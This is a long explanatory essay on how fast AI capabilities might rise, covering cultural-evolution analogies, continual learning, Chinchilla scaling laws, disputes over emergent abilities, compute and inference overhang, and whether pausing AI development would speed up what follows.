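The archaeological record also suggests a slower process than the release of a ready-made stock. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission in the human lineage*, assess how people must have passed on 103 cultural traits from the last 3.3 million years. They conclude that people could explain things openly to one another by 600,000 years ago, perhaps with gestures and words, and that modern language reached a tipping point between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution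 of human culture* dates the earliest evidence of cumulative culture to roughly 750,000–125,000 years ago. Simpler traditions lasted far longer. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, find no gap in the early African record of stone tools large enough to suggest that toolmakers ever lost their knowledge.

Genes and culture were changing each other all this time. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) describes how stone tools may have favored hands with a stronger grip, which then made more demanding tools possible. Key also describes the transitions between species and between technologies as gradual and overlapping, and lists cognition and language among the traits linked to Stone Age culture. To that extent, culture helped to build the capacity that later culture depended on, and the human jump involved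 feedback as well as an unused ability to learn. The nearest parallel in AI would be systems that help to develop their successors, which is one of the routes Pope still allows.

Humans do seem to have had some unused capacity later on. A commenter on Kulveit's post dates the real break to the start of farming, about 12,000 years ago, and notes that farming arose independently in six places. Human brains have changed little since then, so most of the enormous gains must have come from accumulated knowledge and larger, better-connected populations.

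### Whether a known cause still counts as evidence

Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, argues that even if Pope were right about the cause of the human jump, the jump would still be evidence for a sudden rise of AI. His reasoning is that people would consider such a rise less likely if civilization had needed millions of years of steady gains to get this far, so its faster development must make one more likely.

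In a comment on Mowshowitz's post, Pope replies that a sudden human rise was almost certain once fast-learning brains could pass on what they learned, whether or not intelligence generally tends to increase suddenly. An outcome that is nearly certain under both hypotheses doesn't favor either one.

As with Christiano's reply, much depends on how likely the human jump was without such a general tendency. If the chance was 80%, a forecaster who started with a 20% probability of leaps could raise it to 24% at most. Mowshowitz later accepted that a sufficiently inevitable outcome wouldn't be evidence, but thinks most people wouldn't have found this one obvious in advance. Researchers still disagree about what made human culture different, so Pope's near-certainty seems excessive. But even if the jump was somewhat short of inevitable, it might raise the probability of leaps by only a few percentage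 points.

Mowshowitz also thinks that Pope's two routes to a fast takeoff resemble culture more than Pope allows. AI systems that contribute to AI research are like people who work out how to train other people, and AI systems that look for training data are like adults who prepare lessons for children. Many fast copies of a human-level AI researcher could speed up progress by factors of ten. If AI took over research jobs gradually, this speedup might take a few years, which Mowshowitz still considers sudden compared with tens of thousands of years of cultural transmission, thousands of years of farming and a few centuries of industry.

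The comparison shows how short a "gradual" AI takeoff would be by historical standards. It is weaker as evidence of acceleration, because people divide recent history into finer periods than remote history. That alone would tend to bunch a list of milestones near the present.

### AI systems that keep what they learn

Pope's calculation of waste covers the compute used in training but leaves out whatever AI systems work out while people use them. Kulveit suggests explaining something new to GPT-4, opening a new chat window, and checking whether the information carried over. A person would remember it, but GPT-4 started each chat from the same trained network. In this respect it resembled an animal without culture, because it could work out something useful during a task and lose it when the task ended.

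Continual learning, in which systems go on acquiring lasting knowledge and skills after their initial training, would change this. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, explains why it might matter by dividing cultural progress into three parts. People generate ideas and pass them on, select the ones that make sense or work, and keep building on the results. Byrnes thinks Pope concentrates on the first part, which language models already do well. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with only pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics without any new data, because they can tell good ideas from bad ones and build on the good ones.

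When Byrnes wrote, AI could already learn in this open-ended way in fields where a program can check every result, such as chess and formal mathematics. In other fields, publicly available models could build on their own conclusions only within a single context window (the text a model can take in at once) or through further training by their developers. Byrnes left open the possibility that this would change within a year.

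Byrnes also questions the limit Pope puts on learning from new data. The value of an experiment depends heavily on who chooses and interprets it, and some scientists have made far more lasting progress than others with the same amount of measurement. Many useful results are already in published papers that nobody has analyzed well. An AI system with good judgment might therefore make a lot of progress before it needed new laboratory experiments.

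Continual learning could draw on a large amount of experience. If a company ran 100,000 copies of an AI worker and shared each copy's lessons with all the others every night, every copy would gain 100,000 working days of experience a day, or about 270 years' worth. The real gain would be much smaller because many of the copies would learn the same things, but human teachers can't share experience on anything like this scale. A computer can also copy a trained network exactly, which avoids the errors that limit human and animal traditions. Combining what different copies have learned is harder, because one change to a network can spoil another.

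Perfect copying preserves mistakes too. In simulations by Lewis and Laland, groups that often modified their traits but rarely lost any ended up with a large, varied culture that was not very useful, because they never settled on a best approach. AI systems that shared everything could end up in a similar state unless they were good at discarding what didn't work. Selection, Byrnes's second ingredient, may then limit them more than memory or copying does.

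Before culture, almost all human learning died with the learner, whereas AI developers can already collect what their systems produce and use it to train the next model. Pope noted in 2023 that this practice was becoming popular. If a company did this every six months and then switched to nightly updates, lessons would spread about 180 times as often. That would be a big change, but far less than 100,000-fold, and more frequent updates don't by themselves create more knowledge.

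Continual learning could also arrive in stages. A system can remember some facts by saving notes and rereading them, without any change to its network, and a company can retrain its models every month before it can do so every night. Each step is useful, so by Christiano's argument companies should take them early and abilities should rise fairly smoothly. The copying models may be a reason to doubt this. In them, a culture that loses knowledge slightly faster than it gains it never gets far, and a slight improvement can be enough for knowledge to accumulate instead. The clearest sign that AI had crossed such a threshold would be a group of systems that, like the mathematicians, kept getting better the longer it ran, with no new data from people.

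## The scaling hypothesis and what it predicts about speed

Culture let humans do far more with brains that had hardly changed. According to the scaling hypothesis, a learner can also become more capable just by being made larger and given more to learn from. Gwern Branwen argued for this in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay about GPT-3, which was 117 times the size of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-2.

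In the strong form of the hypothesis, researchers need only a design they can enlarge fairly uniformly, and GPT-3's design may already qualify. As they train bigger networks on more varied data, sophisticated behavior appears because it is the easiest way to do well on all of it. Gwern contrasts this with a "weak scaling hypothesis", which the essay attributes to the AI laboratory DeepMind. In the weak form, researchers must still invent an algorithm for each part of the mind, such as memory or exploration, and compute then makes each part powerful. By Gwern's account, DeepMind expected few surprises from this approach until somebody put the parts together.

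Scaling laws are evidence for the scaling hypothesis, but they describe only prediction error. They could hold for another ten years while models remained good at predicting text and poor at science.

Gwern expects more than that because the remaining errors get harder to remove as a model improves. By Gwern's illustrative figures, a model that guesses at random needs 8 bits to predict each character, and one that uses letter frequencies needs about 5. Sentences begin to make sense at around 2 bits, and people need about 0.7. When the average error is already low, large differences in understanding barely change it. A model that always picks the right pronoun for someone named Janelle beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character. To remove the last errors, a model would have to follow arguments and keep track of who has died. Before GPT-3, Gwern could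 not fault this reasoning but was not convinced by it, because the method might have required more text than exists.

### What ten times more compute buys

The standard formula for a language model's prediction error, or loss, is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind popularized this formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to limited data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly those two terms shrink.

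*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula and got E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, and loss for a given amount of compute is lowest at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make both the model and the dataset about 3.2 times as large. The table starts from Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann's team built to test their results.

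| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Error from size | Error from data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.921 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

Ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible error but less than 3% of the total error. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token, e^−L, rises from 13.9% to 14.6%, and a perfect predictor would reach only 16.2%.

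These coefficients are reported more precisely than the evidence supports. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Under the resulting formula, developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, though Chinchilla itself had used 20. The formula's error margins were also so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann's team probably had fewer than 500.

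Correct fitting doesn't remove the uncertainty, because quite different curves can match the same data. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for curves that fit at least as well as the one the usual procedure returns. Extended to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. If training compute keeps growing four- to sixfold a year, that difference amounts to between one and a half and three and a half years. Shorter extrapolations are safer. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions got worse the further they were extrapolated in compute.

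### Two opposite inferences about speed

If ability follows compute, takeoff should proceed as fast as companies can obtain chips, electricity and money. At recent growth rates, training compute increases tenfold every 15 to 20 months, so the reducible error falls by about a third in that time. To be a year ahead of its rivals, a laboratory would need four to six times their compute. Power stations and data centers also take time to build, and outsiders can see them going up. A government that believed the hypothesis could forecast the next few years reasonably well.

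But if the method needs no further insight, anyone willing to pay for more compute can scale up sooner. Gwern put the cost of GPT-3's training compute at about $5 million and expected successors to use 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. Gwern thought most rival laboratories were held back by a lack of conviction that scaling would work. At the same price per unit of compute, a thousandfold increase would have cost about $5 billion and achieved four or five years of ordinary growth in a single training run.

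Both inferences use the same curve, but they differ over whether anyone can move far along it at once by spending much more. That depends largely on how much the leading training runs already cost. A thousandfold increase from $5 million is $5 billion, which a large company could have afforded. The same increase from $1 billion is about $1 trillion, which hardly anyone could pay. So the argument for a sudden leap in spending was strongest in 2020, when GPT-3 could have triggered much larger projects, and it weakens as training budgets grow.

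### Smooth loss and uneven abilities

Neither inference lets us forecast ability unless we can connect ability to loss. Gwern thought the loss had fallen by about half from GPT-2 to GPT-3, though this seems to compare a figure in bits with one in a larger unit. In the same unit, the fall was about a quarter. Either way, the loss curve gave no indication that GPT-3 would be able to learn new tasks from a few examples, which GPT-2 mostly couldn't do. Gwern extrapolates the curve to a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute and predicts a further 30% fall in loss, but answers "I don't know" to the question of what such a model could do, and isn't aware of anyone who does.

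Gwern's explanation is that networks learn whatever is easiest first. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition, so at first it memorizes. As the data grows, memorizing takes up too much space, and eventually the general method becomes the easier way to predict the text. The network's answers to unfamiliar sums then improve abruptly.

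The average loss can still fall evenly. Suppose there are 1,000 such skills, each of which lowers the loss by 0.0001, and each increase in scale adds another ten. The loss falls by 0.001 each time, in a straight line, even though each skill appears in one step. If one of those skills were the ability to do AI research unaided, the line would look no different when it appeared.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. A well-known case is three-digit addition, where accuracy was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*). The large jump from 8% to 80% came with a 13-fold increase in size. If compute rises in proportion, that increase would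 take about a year and a half to two years at recent growth rates.

### Are the jumps an artifact of scoring?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which makes steady improvement look sudden. If a model gets each token right with probability p and an answer has n tokens, the probability that the whole answer is right is roughly p^n. With five tokens, raising p from 60% to 80% and then to 95% raises the score from 8% to 33% and then to 77%.

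"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that GPT-3 models' improvement at arithmetic looked much less sudden when answers received partial credit. With more test questions, even the small models scored better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

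Berti and colleagues object that partial credit can measure the wrong thing. A model that adds 4,237 and 5,487 and answers 2,724 instead of 9,724 may have only one token wrong, but it is off by 7,000. They also point to tasks on which scores jumped even with partial credit, such as writing words in a phonetic alphabet. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models did no better than guessing on some tasks until their loss fell below a certain value, even under continuous measures. Berti and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a model trained mostly on web pages memorized almost nothing from a small set of biographies until the biographies' share of the data passed a threshold, although it had seen each fact thousands of times.

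Partial credit matters less for takeoff than this dispute might suggest, because real work is often all-or-nothing too. One false step makes a proof invalid, for example. If a job requires 100 correct steps, a worker who is 95% reliable at each step finishes it 0.6% of the time. At 99% reliability the figure is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. Workers who catch and fix their own mistakes do better, but a steady gain in reliability can still make a system useful for long jobs rather suddenly.

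Schaeffer and colleagues have a good reply to the claim that nobody could foresee such a jump. Anyone who had measured the reliability of single steps could have predicted it. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI went further, describing their work under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". Foreseeing general intelligence would require a smooth measure of whatever makes AI transformative, and forecasters would have to choose the right measure beforehand.

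Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that fits both sides' evidence. They trained hundreds of small networks of each size to add long numbers, changing only the random starting point. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that had learned the method and one that had not, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with size, so a chart with a single network at each size could show either a smooth climb or a leap, depending on the random starting points. The two groups still appeared when error was measured on a continuous scale. The researchers also partly reset a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and retrained it 80 times. The results split in a similar way, though much of what those models learned or failed to learn was how to answer a multiple-choice question.

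If this also holds for the largest models, which developers can't afford to train hundreds of times, one company's new model might leap ahead while the average across companies rose smoothly. Suppose a model of a given size has a 30% chance of gaining some important ability, and five companies each train one. There is an 83% chance that at least one of the five models gains it, so the ability would probably appear well before most models had it.

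Data on many models together look smoother. Berti and colleagues describe a comparison of thousands of public models that found no sharp transition on any of twelve standard tests. But smooth trends can still be hard to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found that performance improved predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them. Results on the other 28 included breakthroughs, noise and cases where models with lower loss did worse. Most of these irregularities make precise forecasts harder, but only the breakthroughs favor a sudden takeoff.

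### Scaling since GPT-3

Gwern reviewed the hypothesis in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) and later added comments, some dated 2025. The hypothesis predicted the scaling curves better than it predicted what people would do with the models. The curves had not bent by 2022, and Gwern expected $10 million training runs to become ordinary. Gwern's guess that automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden improvement has held up very well. But Gwern also expected the big technology companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models, and now calls this the most important wrong prediction. The success of ChatGPT panicked those companies into offering that access. Gwern also forecast that continual learning would simply happen once models trained on a constant stream of new data, and later commented that research still supports this but nobody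 uses it in practice.

The loss formula covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success, and the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. OpenAI's o3, which uses both, scored 87.7% on a test of PhD-level science questions. Berti and colleagues note that this is above the level of human experts.

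This fits the strong hypothesis fairly well, since the new methods are general and improve with more compute. In 2020 Gwern wondered whether people would soon be discussing a model 100 times the size of GPT-3 as the core of an agent that learned thousands of tasks, such as coding. In 2025 Gwern added the comment "Roughly, yes." But developers had to add a new kind of training, so a company that only scaled up text prediction would have missed part of the gain.

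Reasoning at run time can also raise ability abruptly without any change to the network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example that models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. A network does a limited amount of calculation for each token, but it can spread a long sum over many tokens by writing out intermediate results. However, the extra calculation costs money every time. If a laboratory has enough chips to run 100,000 human-level workers, but each needs 100 words of reasoning for every word of finished work, the laboratory can run only about 1,000. The most capable version of a new system may therefore be scarce at first.

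These methods may help to explain why models have become capable sooner than one of Gwern's extrapolations would suggest. The essay estimated, in a calculation it called irresponsible, that a model would need 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute to predict text as well as people do. At four- to sixfold growth a year, training compute would have reached only 2,500 to 26,000 times GPT-3's by the start of 2026. Yet the safety report found that leading models outperformed PhD-level experts on some scientific tests. Forecasters who don't expect a takeoff until models predict text as well as people do could easily expect it too late.

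### Limits on data, money and power

In the loss formula, a larger model can't fully make up for a shortage of text. With 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss stays above 1.892 however many parameters the model has, whereas a hundredfold increase in compute brings it down to 1.886 if there is enough text. If compute grows fivefold a year and developers keep to 20 tokens per parameter, they need about 2.2 times as much text every year, and the supply of human-written text grows much more slowly. Developers can reuse text, but a model learns less from a passage it has already seen, and *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for repetition to the formula. Reinforcement learning eases the shortage wherever a program can check the answers, because the model's own attempts then become training data.

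Money and electricity set a less flexible limit. If training compute grows fivefold a year and chips deliver 1.4 times as much computation per dollar and per watt each year, spending and power use have to grow about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that cost $1 billion and drew 100 megawatts would be followed four years later by one that cost $163 billion and drew 16 gigawatts, roughly the output of 16 large nuclear reactors.

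Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Small-Scale Experiments* that preliminary experiments, not the final training run, now account for most of the cost of developing a model. They found that researchers can identify a scaling law using networks with as few as 4 million parameters if they try a few hundred training settings at each size, which could make some of this work much cheaper. They also warn that small errors grow when researchers extrapolate from such networks.

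If budgets and power supplies stopped growing, compute would increase only as fast as chips improved. At 1.4 times a year, a tenfold increase would take almost seven years instead of 15 to 20 months. Under the scaling hypothesis, takeoff speed therefore depends heavily on whether AI reaches human level before this slowdown, while compute is still growing rapidly, or after it, when years could pass between large improvements.

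A shock could start the slowdown earlier. In 2022 Gwern worried most about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which could wreck the factories that make advanced chips and set progress back several years. Gwern was less concerned about a shortage of investment, because chips would keep improving in the meantime and developers could later catch up using the overhang.

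## Unused hardware and the speed of takeoff

Developers can catch up after an interruption only if computing power has accumulated faster than they used it. People who worry about a hardware overhang have at least three different situations in mind. Developers might be able to spend far more on training than they do. The chips that train a model might afterwards run an enormous number of copies of it. Or chips might accumulate while governments hold AI development back. Each could happen without the other two, and they don't all speed up takeoff in the same way.

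### The gap between budgets and training costs

In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), Andy Jones describes an overhang as a period when people could already build transformative AI but don't, because nobody has realized it is possible. Jones feared that GPT-3 was about to end such a period. He forecast projects 100 times larger than GPT-3 at companies like Google and Facebook, with timelines "measured in months".

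The argument is mostly a comparison of budgets. GPT-3 had cost $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on equipment and buildings, or very roughly $100 billion between them. A $1 billion training run would have taken about 1% of that. Waymo, the self-driving car company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that was much further from making money.

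Jones also thought the compute could be much cheaper. At the prices behind the $5 million estimate, 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP cost about $1,000. Gaming cards could in theory do the same work for $25, though Jones suspected other bottlenecks would keep anyone from getting near that figure.

Most of the obstacles Jones considered looked surmountable. A model 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 would need about 10 trillion tokens of text, but the world's 130 million books contain more than that. Connecting 500,000 chips instead of 500 would be hard, and engineers might need longer than a few months to learn how. The supply of chips was a tighter limit. Even in 2020, the unused money could have supported much more scaling than the unused hardware. GPT-3 needed about $5 million worth of chips for a year, or 1% of what Nvidia sold to data centers in a quarter. A project 100 times larger would have needed the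 whole quarter's sales, so several companies couldn't have attempted one at once without waiting for factories to make more chips.

Jones thought that what happened after a thousandfold increase would depend on how good the resulting model was. If it clearly beat people at a wide range of paid work, investment might grow by another factor of 1,000, to $1 trillion, a share of national output that a government can commit, judging by the Apollo program. If it didn't, progress would slow to the pace at which chips improve.

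Nine months later, a reader pointed out that nobody had announced anything close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones agreed that events had fallen well short of the essay's fears and called the essay "shrill". Jones now thought a hundredfold increase within 18 months was very unlikely, though a tenfold one was still possible. Jones had reacted unusually strongly to GPT-3 and had assumed that this reaction was typical. Jones still thought the budgets could have been far larger, but the people who controlled them had been much harder to convince than expected.

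The argument for a sudden jump in spending has a real weakness, because companies turn unspent money into compute only as fast as their executives decide to, and large organizations can believe something for years without acting on it. One commenter gave the example of carmakers, which had long been able to see that electric cars were the future. At the usual four- to sixfold growth a year, training compute takes about three years to increase a hundredfold. If the industry achieved the increase Jones had in mind at that pace, the overhang sustained the existing trend without causing a jump above it.

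Spare manufacturing capacity worked much the same way. Newman (2026), in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, notes that before ChatGPT appeared, factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and could switch to new designs fairly easily. This let the supply of AI chips grow extremely fast once companies wanted them, but the growth still took years.

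By 2026 companies had used up most of the reserve that Jones described. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. That is half the combined spending that Jones estimated for three of the largest technology companies in the essay's comparison. The $50 billion covers far more than one training run, but a hundredfold increase would still come to $5 trillion, roughly Germany's yearly output. In April 2026, *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that leading laboratories were worried they had spent too little or had failed to secure the chips, electricity and data centers they needed. Companies in that position have very little idle hardware with which to exploit a new idea.

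The largest training run uses only a small part of the world's AI chips, so the rest are another reserve of compute. If a laboratory owned a tenth of all the chips and used a tenth of its share for one run, anyone who commandeered every chip would have 100 times as much compute as that run, without building anything. A commenter on a model of AI pauses notes that this reserve grows as the world makes more chips. But it would be hard to use, because the chips are spread across many data centers, belong to competing companies, and are mostly busy with paying customers. A government might manage it in an emergency, but no company could do it by raising its budget, which was the route Jones feared.

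### How many copies a training run leaves behind

In a discussion beneath Jones's essay, Gwern used the term "neural net overhang" for the fact that a powerful network costs millions of times more to create than to run. By the essay's figures, GPT-3 could write about 500 pages for a dollar, so its training budget would have bought 2.5 billion pages. Anyone with enough hardware to create a human-level AI could therefore run a great many of them.

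One reader found the ratio reassuring, because a system so expensive to train can't quickly retrain itself. Gwern replied that it wouldn't need to. GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples without any change to the network. Developers can also adapt a trained network to related work, or compress it into a much smaller one, for a fraction of the original cost.

The number of copies follows from the approximation that training takes about 6ND operations, where N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Generating text takes only about 2N operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, because the computer doesn't have to work out how to adjust the network. If the developer spends as much computation on generating text as on training, the number of tokens is

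6ND / 2N = 3D

The size of the network cancels out. A bigger network costs more to run, but its training needed proportionally more hardware.

If a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days, the same chips can generate 45 trillion tokens in the next 90 days, or about 5.8 million a second. If each copy works at 10 tokens a second, somewhat faster than people talk, the developer can run about 580,000 copies at once. Because the copies can operate around the clock, they would work as many hours as some 2.5 million people with full-time jobs.

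The result is sensitive to what goes into it:

| Change to the example | Copies running at once |
|---|---|
| None | 580,000 |
| Training on 1.4 trillion tokens, as for Chinchilla | 54,000 |
| Training over 180 days, on half as many chips | 290,000 |
| Chips only a fifth as efficient at generating text as at training | 116,000 |
| Reinforcement learning doubles the training compute, still within 90 days | 1.2 million |
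| Each token of finished work needs 100 tokens of reasoning | 5,800 |

Chips may run less efficiently when a model writes text than when it is trained. During training, a chip can process many tokens together because the text already exists. A model that is writing has to produce its tokens one after another, and the chip may spend much of its time fetching parameters from memory. Developers compensate by serving many users at once. Long documents still require more computation because the network has to refer back to all the earlier tokens, and the estimate of 2N operations leaves that work out.

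When a developer trains a model with more compute, the same hardware can run more copies of it afterward. With 100 times the compute, a developer would ideally train on ten times as much text, so the number of copies also rises tenfold if the training time stays the same.

Until the day the first human-level model arrived, the chips that could run half a million copies of it could have been running nearly as many copies of the previous model. Having that many copies would multiply the effect of any jump in ability between the two models, but it wouldn't create a jump. If the previous model could do 95% of the job and people handled the rest, the new one would bring a big improvement to a workforce that already existed. The change would be abrupt only if the previous model had been almost useless for the work, which can happen in long tasks where one mistake ruins the result.

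They also aren't free. A laboratory that is short of chips must take them away from its customers or postpone its next training run.

### Why many copies may not equal one abler mind

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* assumes that 100 times as many AI researchers produce only ten times as much research, because they are clones. By that rule, 580,000 copies would do the work of about 760 independent researchers. The paper's square-root rule is a guess, expected to hold only while there are plenty of easy improvements to find. But there are fairly strong reasons for some discount of this kind. Copies of one network know the same things and tend to have the same ideas. Much research also has to happen in order, because researchers need the result of one experiment to design the next.

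Running more copies of a model helps most when someone can check the answers. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof and the attempts are independent, 5,000 copies have a 99% chance that at least one succeeds, and a program can pick out the proof that works. More attempts don't help if the problem requires an idea that the model never has. When nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, as with many questions of strategy, the best answer may go unnoticed among thousands of poor ones.

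A developer could instead use the same compute for speed, running 58,000 copies at 100 tokens a second. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast can finish a long chain of reasoning in a tenth of the time, which no number of slower colleagues can do. However, hardware limits how fast a single copy can run, and faster thinking does not make experiments run faster.

The copy calculation is good evidence that human-level AI would be plentiful soon after it became possible, but weak evidence that AI would quickly go far beyond the human level. Whether it would do so depends on what the copies could discover, and especially on whether they could improve AI itself.

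### The case that a pause speeds up what follows

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* tests a worry about pausing AI development. Suppose every country banned progress in AI for five years and then lifted the ban completely. Chips would keep improving during the ban, so developers could train much larger models than before as soon as it ended. Abilities might rise very quickly, or even jump, until they were back on their old trend. Safety researchers would then have less time to study each generation of models than if there had been no ban, and society would have less time to adapt.

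The size of the effect depends heavily on what grows during the pause. If companies kept spending the same amount on training, and chips provided 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, a training run after five years could use about 5 times as much compute. If the total stock of computing power doubled every six months, the stock would be about 1,000 times as large after five years.

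*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* describes another way a pause could backfire. In the model, AI ability depends on spending, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, and the explosive part of takeoff begins at a fixed level of ability. If people hold back work on software, AI reaches that level through more spending and better chips instead. The explosive part then begins with more software improvements left to find and more hardware to run the AI copies that look for them.

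In one comparison, spending on training rises three times as fast before takeoff. This raises the peak speed from 25.5 to 28 factors of ten a year if the model excludes the extra copies, and from 24 to 52 if it includes them. Speeds this high could last only briefly before the improvements ran out. The author picked several inputs arbitrarily, presents the numbers as illustrations, and warns that the work may be wrong in important ways. These caveats weaken the numbers but not the general point that slowing one source of progress can leave more of it for later.

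### Looking for overhang in other technologies

If pauses regularly led to rapid catching up, the history of technology should contain examples. AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a technology that followed a clear trend, stopped for an outside reason such as a war or a law, and then advanced rapidly because its main input had improved during the pause.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 and didn't properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft during the Second World War, but private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958. Once they could, records rose very fast for two years, but they didn't quite return to the earlier trend, and then progress paused again. Few people put much money into such cars, and somebody might have fitted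 a jet engine sooner if the record had mattered more.

Optical cables and particle accelerators also show pauses followed by steep growth, but these pauses happened because existing designs were running out of room for improvement. Progress resumed when engineers found better designs. One generation of optical cable took unusually long because it needed three separate changes to work together. These cases resemble an algorithmic overhang more than the effects of a ban.

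Bans are rarely reversed completely. The United States prohibited alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Industrial methods improved during that time, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. In 1974 American scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed them a year later under strict guidelines, and the field is still more tightly regulated than before the halt. Advocates of nuclear power hope that lighter regulation would bring construction costs back down to 1960s levels, but they don't expect costs to fall as low as they would be now if the 1960s trend had continued.

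A follow-up comment on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* discusses the US navy between the world wars, which may have shown something like overhang. No other great power's navy did, and the size of a navy depends more on international politics than on technology.

AI Impacts concludes that after a pause, AI would more likely grow at its old rate or more slowly. Governments extend bans or replace them with other rules, investors move their money elsewhere, and skilled people change careers. A ban would also reduce demand for AI chips, since AI is one of their main markets, so the chips would improve more slowly. Jet engines, by contrast, had plenty of buyers who weren't trying to break speed records.

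A reader of AI Impacts objected that most technologies are held back by research into the technology itself, so a pause in that research leaves nothing to catch up with. AI may instead be held back mainly by compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone is training new models. The objection seems right, and it makes the historical search less informative than one might expect from the number of graphs, because few of those technologies depended on a single input that was improving as fast as AI chips are. The closest case, the land speed record, did show some catching up.

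The point about demand also depends on what a government bans. Companies would stop buying chips for AI if nobody could use it, but if a government banned only the training of more capable models, they would still need chips to serve the models they had. The shortage that Albergotti described came partly from demand growing faster than the laboratories expected, so the incentive to build data centers could easily remain under a ban on training.

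### Pauses in which compute keeps growing

Most proposals from 2026 call for that kind of pause. The best known is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project. Under it, the United States and China would agree to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause AI development at about the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume in 2040. Both would keep building data centers during the pause.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a simple model of what happens when AI development resumes after a pause. Takeoff runs from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything, and takes 18 months at full speed. The stock of compute doubles every six months, and research speed doubles each time compute quadruples. After a one-year pause at the start of takeoff, a laboratory has four times the compute and does research twice as fast. In the model,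 takeoff then takes about 11 months instead of 18, so the pause delays the end by only 5 months. After a five-year pause, research would go 32 times as fast and takeoff would take about a month.

In this model, a shorter takeoff isn't necessarily more dangerous. A one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly 5 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything about safety during it. The laboratory waits while its AI is still fairly harmless, and later spends less time with each of the more dangerous systems. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises that chance, because the laboratory then waits with a dangerous system already in use.

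But the result assumes that the danger of moving to a stronger system depends only on how much stronger it is. People who fear an overhang think that speed itself is dangerous, because it leaves no time to notice and correct problems. Gan acknowledges that if danger rises more than proportionally with speed, catching up after a pause could add risk. The model therefore shows how much faster takeoff might be, but its conclusion about safety rests largely on an assumption that people who worry about overhang would reject.

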